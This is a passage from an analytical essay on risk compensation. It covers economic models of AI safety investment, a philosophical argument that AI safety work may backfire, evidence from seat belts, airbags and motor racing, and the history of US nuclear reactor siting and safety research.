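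Without regulation, each company adds 0.5 to the product's safety level, so the final level is 1 and each earns 0.75. Suppose the law requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach at least 0.9. The developer then does no safety work, because it knows the specialist must reach 0.9 regardless. The developer's profit rises to 0.9, the specialist's falls to 0.09, and the product is less safe than without the law. Any minimum between 0.75 and 1 has this effect, but a minimum slightly above 1 makes the product safer.

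A minimum safety level for both companies prevents the developer from leaving all the safety work to the specialist. If the developer must reach 0.55 and the final product 1.1, safety rises above its unregulated level and each company earns about 0.80. Both gain because each can now count on the other's contribution. Outside safety research might crowd out a developer's own efforts, as the weak law does.

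Tsoy (2026) reaches a more encouraging result in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, which analyses a provider that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The businesses bear the cost when the model gives customers bad advice or insults them, so they are willing to pay for a safer model or to train it further themselves. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because lower accident costs help a business take sales from its rivals. The provider may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of the benefit. In this analysis, legal minimums for the provider's or the businesses' safety investment raise that investment and don't backfire, though strict ones reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

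Even here, safer use can raise the total cost of accidents. In Tsoy's equations, with identical businesses and flat subscription fees, output is proportional to 1 − c, where c is the cost per unit, including accidents, and 1 is the most any customer would pay. If other costs are 0.3 per unit, cutting accident costs from 0.2 to 0.1 per unit raises output by 20% and lowers the total cost of accidents by 40%. Cutting them from 0.6 to 0.4 triples output and doubles the total cost of accidents, because accidents had been keeping most customers away. Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophes, for which businesses would bear only a small part of the harm.

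### The doomed climber

In all these models, safety work helps in some circumstances. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, give an argument that safety work makes things worse whenever AI is bound to fail eventually. They imagine a rock climber four feet off the ground who asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she is certain to fall eventually, the chalk only lets her fall from higher up. Their argument about AI has four premises.

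1. A safety failure will occur. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we take safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

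The argument concludes that we shouldn't take safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. They exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, which don't obviously make the instruments more dangerous over time.

The first premise matters most. Suppose safety measures triple the damage from a failure but reduce its probability from 100% to 30%. Expected harm then falls by a tenth. Cappelen and colleagues use "optimism" to mean the hope that safety will outpace danger, and they give three reasons to doubt it. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety also gets harder to reach, like hitting an ever smaller bullseye, whereas causing damage takes no such precision. And if AI's power to protect grows in step with its power to harm, a brief lapse will do more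 damage the later it comes.

These are good reasons to expect failure over a long enough period, but they don't make it certain. A constant 1% chance of failure each year leads to failure eventually, but if the chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of ever failing is less than 2%. People might also stop making AI more powerful. The premise depends on a forecast that the yearly risk will never fall fast enough, and the three obstacles are little help in judging how likely that is.

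The second premise fails if damage has a ceiling. Once a system could kill everyone, extra power may add little to the harm, and delaying the failure gives people more years to live. Cappelen and colleagues accept that the argument would then apply only below that level, though they suggest that an AI could do worse than kill everyone. Others reject the premise because we can limit the damage from a failure, as a net under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues call this reply mitigation, and answer that it faces the same obstacles as prevention. Mitigation might also spread out the times at which failures occur. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, since the climber could also grab them to slow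 her fall. The argument also doesn't apply to any other safety measure that both prevents failures and makes them less harmful.

The third premise concerns only the first failure. Unlike a fall, which ends the climb, an AI accident needn't end AI development. In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving the village is plainly right, even though it makes the first attack larger. They call this kind of reply holism because it considers the whole course of events. They answer that destroying the village might prompt precautions that save the town, and that AI that seems safe might attract more funding and so bring the final disaster sooner.

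Another holist reply is that a serious early failure would teach people how to prevent later ones. Cappelen and colleagues respond that the original argument applies again to each new climb, and that people may be too slow to apply the lessons. This response is hard to reconcile with their answer about the village. If people learn enough from small disasters to prevent large ones, final failure is less certain than the first premise requires, but if they don't, allowing the small disasters only adds to the deaths. The point about funding avoids this difficulty but needs evidence about how investors and companies behave.

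Hardly anyone would dispute the fourth premise if "worse" accounts for benefits as well as accidents. The last holist reply is that AI may do enough good to justify even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues call this a dangerous gamble, because an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus, but they say they have no strong views on whether the benefits outweigh the risks. As with aeroplanes, benefits weaken the argument when people can recover from the accidents, but much less when the result is extinction.

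### What theory can't settle without measurements

The models show that safer technology need not reduce total harm, and that competition need not cancel the gain. We can't predict the result for a particular technology from them alone, because plausible changes in the assumptions reverse the answer. To predict the effect of a safety technique on AI, we would need to know at least how far developers are below the performance boundary, how much a small lead is worth, how fast the safety tax rises with performance, and who bears the losses from accidents.

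Some of this is measurable. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which helpful and harmless behaviour improved at similar rates as language models grew. These results are relevant to the safety tax for everyday harms, but they are weak evidence about systems capable of catastrophe. A firm's distance from the performance boundary is harder to observe, since a firm that is holding back and a firm that can't go any further may release identical products. The two would respond differently to a safety breakthrough, but only after it had been published, which is too late to inform the decision to publish.

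## What accident records show after equipment is made safer

For half a century, economists have tried to measure how much of a safety gain people lose by taking more risks, a behavior called risk compensation. Most have studied cars, because governments count road deaths carefully and new safety equipment often arrives on a known date. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians from careless drivers, so a rise in pedestrian deaths after cars become safer may be a sign of risk compensation.

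### Car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s the US government began to require safety equipment in cars. According to the economics website Econlib, this included seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that yearly road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices.

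The economist Sam Peltzman tested that claim in 1975 by estimating what the death rate would have been without the rules and comparing it with the actual rate. His most confident conclusion was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). Fewer car occupants had died, but more pedestrians had, and non-fatal accidents had increased. Peltzman inferred that drivers who felt better protected drove faster or less carefully, and that this cancelled nearly all of the gain.

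The weak point of Peltzman's study is its estimate of what would have happened otherwise. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructs the equations behind that estimate and reports that they were unstable, which would make them useless for prediction. It also argues that Peltzman left out important factors and chose some of the others arbitrarily. In the Chicago Booth Review interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman later called the study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still defends the idea that drivers respond to protection, and says the current dispute is about how much they respond.

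Later estimates of compensation differed widely. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some, but much less than the engineering benefit. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no compensation. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) concluded that compensation was large enough to matter, but couldn't estimate it precisely. This disagreement is unsurprising, because the main evidence is a national death rate that many things were changing at once.

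### Seat belt laws

American states passed seat belt laws in different years, which made a better test possible. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. They looked separately at deaths inside cars and deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom belts can affect only by changing how other people drive.

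When Cohen and Einav simply compared states, 10% more belt use was associated with about 1% more deaths among car occupants. This comparison is misleading because people are more likely to buckle up where the roads are bad. When they compared each state with itself over time, 10% more belt use was associated with 0.5% fewer occupant deaths. When they also used only the changes in belt use that the laws had brought about, the reduction was 1.3%. They found no statistically significant change in deaths among people outside cars, and they suspect that some earlier researchers reported compensation because those researchers ignored why people wear belts.

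Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. The benefit didn't fade as drivers got used to their belts, and in one version of the analysis it grew from about 4% in the first year, which could have been chance, to 8% after four or more years. Most of their estimates again show no effect on deaths among people outside cars, but a few show an increase. When they give populous states more weight, three of four estimates show a rise after a state moved from weak enforcement to strong. Two estimates of proportional changes in the death rate also show a rise, though one is no longer statistically significant when the data extend to 2019. It therefore remains possible that drivers compensated somewhat by taking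 more risks.

Seat belts also reduced the death toll by less than their protection in a crash would suggest. Laboratory evidence suggested that a belt prevents 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in accidents. At 45%, and assuming that people with and without belts crash equally often, raising belt use from 68% to 90% should cut occupant deaths by about 14%. The US government forecast that this increase would save 5,536 lives a year, also about 14% of road deaths. Cohen and Einav estimated that it would save only 1,500 to 3,000.

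Riskier driving by people wearing belts could explain part of the shortfall in lives saved if it mostly killed the drivers themselves, for example on empty rural roads with few pedestrians. But cautious people are also more likely to obey a belt law, and they have fewer crashes in which a belt could help, which could explain some of the shortfall too. The laws clearly saved lives, but the absence of extra pedestrian deaths is weaker evidence that nobody drove differently.

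### Airbags and antilock brakes

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 individual drivers in Washington State, instead of whole states, between 1992 and 1996. Of these drivers, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from skidding. Cautious drivers were more likely to buy cars with these devices. After allowing for that, the study found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

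The data provide only weak support for that conclusion. The sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Government engineers had estimated that early airbags would reduce the probability of injury by 20%, which would mean about three fewer such accidents even if every car had an airbag. A survey of this size could easily miss that difference. Airbags also can't prevent collisions, so drivers who sped because they had one should have had more collisions, and the study didn't detect an increase. The result for antilock brakes is more suggestive, since laboratory tests predicted fewer collisions, but some drivers may have used the brakes wrongly, and the study didn't measure how fast anyone drove.

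Two of the same researchers, Maheshri and Winston (2026), have since criticized most of the field in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*. They argue that crash tests can't show how drivers respond to protection, because nobody in a test is choosing how much danger to accept. Police accident reports are flawed because they leave out every driver who avoided a crash. Maheshri and Winston put more trust in state-level data when an event such as a change in the law allows a fair comparison, although such changes answer only a few questions. If they are right, the belt-law studies deserve more weight than most of the others, and those studies suggest that drivers compensate little or not at all.

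### Racing drivers

Motor racing avoids some of the difficulties of studying ordinary roads because the drivers are all experts, the cars are similar, and officials record every accident. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR, the main American stock car series, and found strong evidence that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that they used races from 1972 to 1993 and estimated that a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving.

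This study estimates only modest compensation among NASCAR drivers, although people often cite NASCAR as an example of large compensation. If a car is 10% less likely to injure its driver in each accident, and accidents rise by 2%, injuries still fall by about 8%. The extra accidents offset less than a fifth of the gain. The study's evidence that drivers compensate at all is strong.

In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) studied a NASCAR rule that required drivers to wear a restraint that stops the head from snapping forward in a crash. Accidents per race went up, but Econlib quotes their finding that the restraint "almost completely eliminated serious driver injury". Spectators and pit crews, who had no such restraint, were at greater risk. This before-and-after comparison is reliable only if nothing else changed how people raced in those years, which is hard to guarantee because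 NASCAR often revises its rules.

Formula One drivers may have fully offset safety improvements by taking more risks. Potter, in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. There were few casualties in those eleven seasons, so the true effect could differ considerably from zero. Still, a full offset is plausible because drivers of that era had good reason to fear for their lives, and drivers held back by fear can speed up more when they feel safer.

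### A helmet in the laboratory

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, tested whether protective gear changes people's general appetite for risk. According to the University of Bath, half of their 80 participants wore a bicycle helmet and half wore a baseball cap. The researchers told them all that the headgear was only there to hold an eye tracker. The participants then did a standard task in which they inflated a balloon on a computer screen. Each pump added to their winnings, but they lost the winnings if the balloon burst. The participants in helmets took more risks than those in caps.

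A helmet doesn't protect against a bursting cartoon balloon, so these participants weren't making the kind of trade Peltzman had in mind. At most, feeling protected affected an unrelated decision. Maheshri and Winston's complaint about controlled tests also applies here, because no one could get hurt. The experiment is a reason to take unconscious compensation seriously, but with 80 people and one short session, it can't show whether cyclists in helmets ride faster, let alone whether they have more injuries.

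### When safety lets more people take part

None of this research measures whether safer equipment leads to more use. Cohen and Einav, and later Anderson and colleagues, count deaths per mile driven, so their results would look the same if seat belts had encouraged people to drive twice as far. How much people drive is more relevant to deployment than how closely they follow the car in front.

Deaths in commercial airline accidents have fallen since the 1970s, even though far more people now fly. Airlines carried roughly 300 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, around fifteen times as many. By the break-even formula, the risk per passenger had to fall by about 93% to keep total deaths level. It fell by more than that, and deaths dropped from well over a thousand a year in the 1970s to about 500 a year in the 2010s.

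American roads had a similar improvement in safety but a worse outcome. Maheshri and Winston report that the fatality rate fell by an average of 3% a year from 1920 to 2010. Over 90 years, that reduces the rate to about 6% of its original level, so driving could have grown about fifteenfold without increasing total deaths. Driving grew far more than that, and annual road deaths rose from about 12,000 in 1920 to roughly 33,000 in 2010.

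We can't blame safety engineers for the difference, because most of the extra driving would probably have happened even if cars had stayed as dangerous as they were in 1920. Cars became cheap, incomes rose and cities spread out. Cheaper tickets explain much of the growth in air travel, but it is hard to believe that billions of people would board aircraft each year at the accident rates of early aviation. Safety probably caused a good part of the growth in flying, and total deaths fell anyway.

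The evidence that safety led to wider use is unusually direct for the miners' safety lamp. The 1835 committee's report of reopened workings and John Buddle's account of the Wallsend seam both drew on first-hand knowledge of the industry. Owners also had an obvious motive, so there is little reason to doubt that the lamp opened gassier seams to mining.

The number of deaths this caused is much less certain. Britain had no government inspectors collecting reports of fatal accidents in coal mines until 1850, so figures for the decades around 1815 depend on what local people happened to record. Frank James found that deaths per ton fell steeply in the north-east after 1815, which is consistent with the lamp working, but pits were also getting deeper and owners were changing how they ventilated them. To show that the lamp raised total deaths, we would need to know how much coal the owners would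 have left in the ground without it. The committee's claim that the lamp led to more accidents is plausible, but it is the judgement of informed witnesses rather than a measurement.

### Why the estimates differ

*Notes on risk compensation* suggests that people compensate more when they have more to gain from taking risks, which would explain why compensation seems greater in racing than in ordinary driving, and greater in driving than in flying. A racing driver who goes slightly faster is noticeably more likely to win. A commuter who does the same gets home a minute or two earlier, and airlines have even less to gain. The better studies roughly fit this order. Drivers offset little or none of the safety benefit of seat belts, about a fifth of the benefit of safety improvements in NASCAR, and perhaps all of it in Formula One. Peltzman's result for ordinary cars doesn't fit, which is one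 more reason to doubt it. The mine owners' behavior does fit, since accepting more danger let them mine a whole seam of coal.

People also have to notice a safeguard before they can respond to it. David Henderson, an economist who writes for Econlib, describes letting his young daughter unbuckle her seat belt to reach a book while he was driving. He slowed from more than 65 miles an hour to 55 and watched the road more closely until she was done. A driver feels a belt and may feel antilock brakes working, but few could say whether their steering column absorbs energy. We might therefore expect hidden equipment to provoke less compensation. Peltzman's data can't show whether it does, because the 1966 rules covered both kinds of equipment. A manufacturer that advertises a hidden safeguard also loses any advantage of keeping it hidden.

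Finally, some responses take much longer than others. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, motorists were unsure of themselves and took more care. Building Speed reports that insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks before returning to normal, while deaths took about two years to climb back. Changes in how equipment is used can be far slower, because an owner who wants to reopen an old pit has to drain it, repair it and hire men. The complaint about reopened workings came twenty years after the lamp was introduced. Researchers who look at only the first few years after a safety improvement may therefore see the change in habits but miss the change in investment.

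### Who bears the risk

Nearly all of these measurements concern people who could be hurt by their own decisions. A motorist who speeds may die in a crash, and that fear limits how much risk he takes even in a very safe car. The owner of a coal mine stayed above ground, away from the danger, and was held back instead by lost output, the law and whatever conscience he had. The same is true of many companies and governments that deploy a dangerous technology.

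Owners whose equipment endangers other people should be most likely to respond to a safer design by taking more risks where a regulator, an insurer or the prospect of a lawsuit had been restraining them and the new design eases that pressure. Owners who never worried about harming others had no restraint to give up, so this group does not necessarily compensate more than drivers do. An estimate from seat belts does little to predict how these owners will react.

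Driverless cars may soon shift some decisions about risk from drivers to companies. Maheshri and Winston expect these cars to make road safety easier to study, because software will choose the speed and passengers will decide only when and where to travel. But a company sets up that software. If the cars become safer, the company can make them drive more assertively or send them into snow and crowded city centres it had avoided, and pedestrians there will have had no say.

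## How reactor safeguards replaced distance from cities

The US government built its first reactors far from towns, so that a release of radioactive material would reach few people. In 1950 its safety advisers published a formula for the zone around a reactor where nobody should live. The radius in miles was one hundredth of the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A large modern reactor produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, so its zone would have a radius of 17 miles. Few electricity companies could buy that much land near their customers, and power lines from remote sites were expensive.

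Engineers offered the containment building as a substitute for distance. The building is a sealed steel or concrete shell around the reactor, meant to hold in whatever escapes from it. *Reactors Downtown*, part of J. Samuel Walker's official history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes these buildings as compensation for sites closer to people. General Electric put a steel shell around a reactor at West Milton, New York, within about 30 miles of Albany. The first commercial plant, completed at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, also had a containment building, as did nearly every American nuclear plant after it.

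### Trading safeguards for miles

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) decided where companies could build reactors. Congress had told it in 1954 to promote commercial nuclear power and to protect the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) argues that the AEC put promotion ahead of regulation and gradually lost public confidence as a result.

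In 1959 the AEC's regulatory staff drafted siting rules that relied mainly on distance. Industry objected that they were too rigid, and so did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts who reviewed applications. The looser criteria that the AEC adopted in 1962 called for an exclusion area where nobody lived, a surrounding zone with few enough residents to protect or evacuate, and a minimum distance to the nearest town of more than about 25,000 people. To set the distances, a company assumed a major accident and calculated the radiation dose at each boundary. Any safeguard that reduced the calculated release therefore allowed a site closer to town.

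In 1964 the safeguards committee wrote to the AEC that engineered safeguards could permit "the reduction of distances required for protection of the public". The American Nuclear Society's *Inherent and engineered safety* quotes this letter to show that better emergency cooling opened up new sites. But at the time the committee considered containment effective and warned that emergency cooling systems, which spray or inject water into an overheating core, might not work in an accident.

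### The Queens proposal

In December 1962 Consolidated Edison, New York City's electricity company, applied to build the largest power reactor in the world at Ravenswood in Queens, across the East River from Manhattan. By the AEC's sample calculation, a reactor of that size needed to be 21.5 miles from the nearest large town, with an exclusion area extending one mile around it. The company's exclusion area measured 675 by 550 feet, and five million people lived or worked within five miles.

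The company's main reason was money, since power lines into the city had to run underground in many places, at about $3 million a mile. A nuclear plant would also not add to the city's smoke and would keep running through a coal strike. The company offered safeguards in place of distance: a dome with two steel shells inside five and a half feet of reinforced concrete, and pumps to return any leak to the interior. Its chairman, Harland Forbes, told Time magazine that the design was "the ultimate in safety".

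Many people in Queens disagreed. In February 1963, around 300 came to a church hall and applauded every speaker who opposed the plant. Residents formed a committee against it, and a city councillor introduced a bill to ban industrial reactors from New York. David Lilienthal, a former chairman of the AEC, told Congress that he "would not dream of living" in Queens beside a large nuclear plant. His successor Glenn Seaborg replied in a speech that he would happily live next door to one.

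Meanwhile, a computer study by the AEC's staff indicated that radiation doses after a major accident would exceed the limits even if every safeguard worked as planned. Members of the safeguards committee found many ways for radioactive material to bypass the double shell. In January 1964 Consolidated Edison withdrew, explaining that it could buy cheap hydroelectric power from Canada. One committee member noticed that this contradicted the company's earlier argument about the cost of power lines. The NRC history concludes that the regulators' private doubts played a major and perhaps decisive part in the withdrawal. The effect of the protests is harder to judge because they came at the same time.

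### An unwritten ban

Because the company had withdrawn, the AEC never had to rule on city reactors, and other companies soon tried to build them. In 1965 Boston Edison proposed a plant nine miles from the centre of Boston, with 250,000 people living within five miles, a twentieth of the daytime figure for Queens. If harm is proportional to the number of people nearby, a reactor in Queens would have needed a 95% lower chance of a large release to be as safe for the public as one on the Boston site. The staff didn't consider even the Boston site acceptable.

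The staff asked the AEC's commissioners to exclude large cities as reactor sites until companies had gained experience with the new safeguards, which the staff thought would take about ten years. Forbes had argued that a reactor was either safe or it wasn't, whether 500 people lived nearby or five million. The staff answered that small accidents were more likely than large ones, and that authorities could evacuate thousands of people but not millions.

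The commissioners refused to announce a ban. The AEC's reactor development division warned that a ban would damage the public image of nuclear safety, and the safeguards committee wanted to leave room for better designs. The commissioners also wanted Congress to renew the government's accident insurance for nuclear plants, which would be hard to justify if reactors were safe enough for cities.

The staff therefore privately discouraged plants in cities. In January 1966 the head of reactor licensing told Boston Edison that he saw no significant safety advance in the company's design and didn't expect the staff to approve the site. The company moved its plant to Plymouth, Massachusetts. Later that year the staff agreed among themselves to oppose any large reactor with more people around it than Indian Point had, a site 24 miles from New York City. A New Jersey company that wanted to build 17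 miles from Philadelphia gave up its site under this unwritten rule.

Consolidated Edison, Boston Edison and the New Jersey company all responded to safer designs by choosing riskier sites, as the theory of risk compensation predicts. They didn't get those sites because a few dozen officials doubted that the safeguards were as good as the companies believed. Risk compensation did occur on a smaller scale, since containment helped make sites like Indian Point acceptable. Without it, companies might still have built many of the same reactors farther away and paid for longer power lines.

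### When containment might fail

In the summer of 1966, while reviewing two large reactors, one at Indian Point and one at Dresden, Illinois, the safeguards committee asked what would happen if the core melted. Members had assumed that containment would hold, as experts expected it to in smaller plants. But large cores give off more heat after shutdown, and manufacturers hadn't enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. Molten fuel could burn through the steel vessel around the core and then through the concrete floor beneath. It could also cause a steam or chemical explosion that broke the building open.

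This removed much of the benefit of having two barriers. Suppose, for illustration, that a core melts once in 10,000 years of operation and that containment independently fails one time in 100. A large release then happens once in a million years. If the melting core breaks the containment, a large release happens once in 10,000 years, a hundred times as often. The companies had already chosen their sites assuming that containment would work.

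The committee drafted a letter urging the AEC to improve emergency cooling and to find designs that could withstand a melted core if that cooling failed. Seaborg feared that publishing the letter would harm the industry. The committee withheld it at the AEC's request, and the AEC set up a task force with half its members from industry. In October 1967 the task force acknowledged that nobody could be certain containment would survive a meltdown. It judged existing emergency cooling good enough to rely on and recommended only a small effort on designs that could cope if cooling failed. The AEC published these findings with a press release that did not indicate what they were.

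From then on, public safety depended mainly on keeping the core from melting. The AEC required better cooling systems but kept licensing large reactors at sites it had already accepted. A General Electric executive suggested that better emergency cooling might justify "compensating adjustments" in the safeguards that limited the damage from an accident. Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, advised against such adjustments because plants still needed both kinds of protection.

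### What the research was for

Some of the AEC's leaders valued safety research mainly as a way to get reactors into cities. In 1965 the chairman of an internal committee on safety research reported that the commissioners' main concern was to prove reactors safe enough for urban sites. Committee members from both the regulatory and the development side thought this was unachievable in the near term and a poor reason for doing research. One of them said that making reactors safer was reason enough.

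The industry had little interest in the research either. At a 1968 meeting, a representative of the manufacturer Combustion Engineering predicted that companies would build reactors in populated areas before any results on core melting were available. This suggests that the industry didn't think it had to wait for the research before building reactors in cities.

The AEC's largest safety project was a test reactor in Idaho called LOFT (Loss-of-Fluid Tests), in which researchers would deliberately drain the cooling water. They had hoped to have it ready by 1965, but poor management, a redesign, strict quality standards and a shortage of money delayed it. The AEC cut its yearly spending on safety research for ordinary reactors from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, partly to pay for work on a more advanced type. Federal budget officials asked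 why safety research should cost more when the AEC was already licensing reactors as safe.

### The cooling tests and hearings

In November and December 1970 researchers in Idaho ran four small tests of emergency cooling. They heated a model core with electricity, let the water escape as if a pipe had broken, and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept most of it away from the core, and about 90% flowed out through the break. The model was a poor copy of a power reactor. Its core was 9 inches long instead of 144, and it had one cooling loop instead of the two to four in a commercial plant, so water had fewer ways to reach the core. But the result surprised the researchers and cast doubt on the calculations companies used to show that their full-sized systems would work.

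Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee found a second problem, in the metal tubes that hold the fuel. If the tubes shatter, the core can collapse into a heap that water can't cool. Manufacturers maintained that the tubes would survive up to 2,700°F (about 1,480°C), but in tests at Oak Ridge the tubes became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

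The AEC tried to keep the Idaho results quiet until the *Washington Post* reported them in May 1971. In June it issued interim rules that limited the tubes to 2,300°F in an accident. To comply, some plants had to cut power, by an estimated 7% or 8% at two reactors in Florida and 2% at Indian Point's second reactor. The Union of Concerned Scientists called for a halt to new operating licences. Scientists at Oak Ridge privately doubted that the temperature limit was low enough. In December the board considering a licence for Indian Point's second reactor said it didn't know enough about the cooling system to grant one.

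The AEC opened national hearings on emergency cooling in January 1972. The hearings continued into 1973 and filled more than 20,000 pages of transcript. Some of the most damaging testimony came from scientists in the AEC's own laboratories. At the end of 1973 the AEC lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F and tightened other requirements. The oldest reactor at Indian Point closed permanently in 1974 because, according to the American Nuclear Society, it couldn't meet the cooling rules.

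In this episode, safety research slowed deployment by revealing a danger. The delay might have been shorter if the AEC had paid for the experiments earlier, before dozens of companies had applied to build plants that depended on the results. According to the NRC history, the cooling problems could be solved with time, money and effort, and eventually were. LOFT did not run its first emergency cooling test with nuclear fuel until December 1978, when the core stayed cooler than the computer models had predicted.

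### Three Mile Island

Less than four months later, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant, about ten miles from Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and turned the flow down. About half the core melted. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel tubes burned inside the containment building, which withstood the pressure and kept in nearly all of the most dangerous radioactive material. The two million people in the area received an average dose of about one thousandth of a rem, less than a chest X-ray gives.

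Containment therefore did much of what its designers had promised. It wasn't tested by the accident that had worried the safeguards committee in 1966, because the operators restored cooling before the molten fuel melted through the steel vessel. Three reactors at Fukushima in Japan came closer to that accident in 2011, when a tsunami cut off the power for cooling. Their cores melted, their containments leaked, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The committee had been right that a prolonged loss of cooling could also defeat containment.

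Three Mile Island also supported the staff's case for distance. During the crisis about 140,000 people left the area, most without being ordered to. That was possible around Harrisburg, but in Queens officials would have had to decide within hours whether to move millions of people, relying on instruments that had already misled the operators. The accident came from a small leak and a human mistake, while engineers had devoted much of their effort to the sudden break of the largest pipe. Safeguards protect best against the accidents their designers have imagined, whereas distance gives some protection whatever the cause.

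### Siting rules for small and advanced reactors

Federal guidance still favours thinly populated sites. *Advanced Reactor Siting Policy Considerations* (Belles, Flanagan and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard for large reactors, which is that the average population density around a new plant shouldn't exceed 500 people per square mile within any radius up to 20 miles. That allows at most about 630,000 people within 20 miles. Indian Point, the AEC's old benchmark, would have failed this test even in 1960, when the density within four miles of the plant averaged about 770 people per square mile.

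Belles and colleagues argue that companies could safely build small and advanced reactors nearer to towns, because these reactors generally contain less radioactive material and many of the designs can cool themselves without pumps or operators. One proposal is to scale the assumed radioactive release to the reactor's heat output, then raise the permitted population density until the risk to society matches that of a large reactor, with some margin left over. The higher density would intentionally offset almost all of the safety gain from the smaller release. If harm rises in proportion to both the release and the population, a reactor with a tenth of the output could have nearly ten times as many neighbours. But replacing one large reactor would take ten of these, so unless the new designs also have fewer accidents, the total risk for the same amount of electricity could be nearly ten times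 higher.

The NRC has moved in this direction more cautiously. Guidance from 2024 keeps the limit of 500 people per square mile for advanced reactors, but allows companies to apply it over a smaller area, extending to twice the distance at which someone could receive a dose of 1 rem in the month after an accident. That dose is about three years' worth of natural background radiation. The NRC has also changed the rules for emergency planning zones, where authorities must be ready to evacuate or shelter people. The zone extends about ten miles around a large reactor. Since the end of 2023, companies building small or advanced reactors have been able to limit it to the area where an accident could deliver 1 rem in four days. That area may end at the plant's fence for some designs.

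In March 2026 the NRC went further with Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules open to any type of commercial reactor. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* explains that a company may now propose a more densely populated site if it shows that the benefits to society outweigh the added risks. The law firm expects this to help plants that serve factories and data centres. Under this test, a dense site doesn't have to be as safe as a remote one, so the NRC could approve a plant that puts more people at risk if its electricity is valuable enough. Consolidated Edison, by contrast, had said its Queens reactor would not endanger the people around it.

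The NRC (2026) proposed in July to offer flexible emergency planning to every type of reactor and to update its siting criteria. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* reports that the proposal keeps the preference for less populated areas but lets companies justify building in denser ones. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the changes would remove "unnecessary conservatism" and speed up the safe deployment of new reactors.

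The case for relaxing the rules is stronger than it was in 1962. Engineers now have decades of operating records and accident research, and a small core has less heat to remove. But most of that experience comes from large water-cooled reactors, and many of the new designs use other coolants and fuels. Part 53 requires companies to assess systematically how a plant could fail, usually by estimating the probability of each chain of failures. For a design that nobody has operated, those estimates will have to come largely from calculations and tests of individual parts. In the 1960s the AEC's staff wanted about ten years of experience with new safeguards at remote sites before accepting those safeguards in place of distance from a city.

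## Reactor accident studies and the growth of nuclear power

So few reactor catastrophes have happened that engineers have had to calculate the risk of one rather than estimate it from past accidents. Between 1957 and 1975 the US government sponsored three large studies of what a bad accident might do. If safety research speeds deployment by reassuring people, these studies should have led companies to order more reactors.

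### WASH-740 and the liability law

An insurance problem led to the first study. In the mid-1950s private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, far more than they offered any other industry, but nobody knew whether that was enough. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, was preparing a law on nuclear liability and asked for an estimate of the possible damage. Brookhaven National Laboratory supplied one in 1957, in a report known as WASH-740. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the NRC's historian, Wellock (2021), gives the report's worst case as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, if a reactor lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed.

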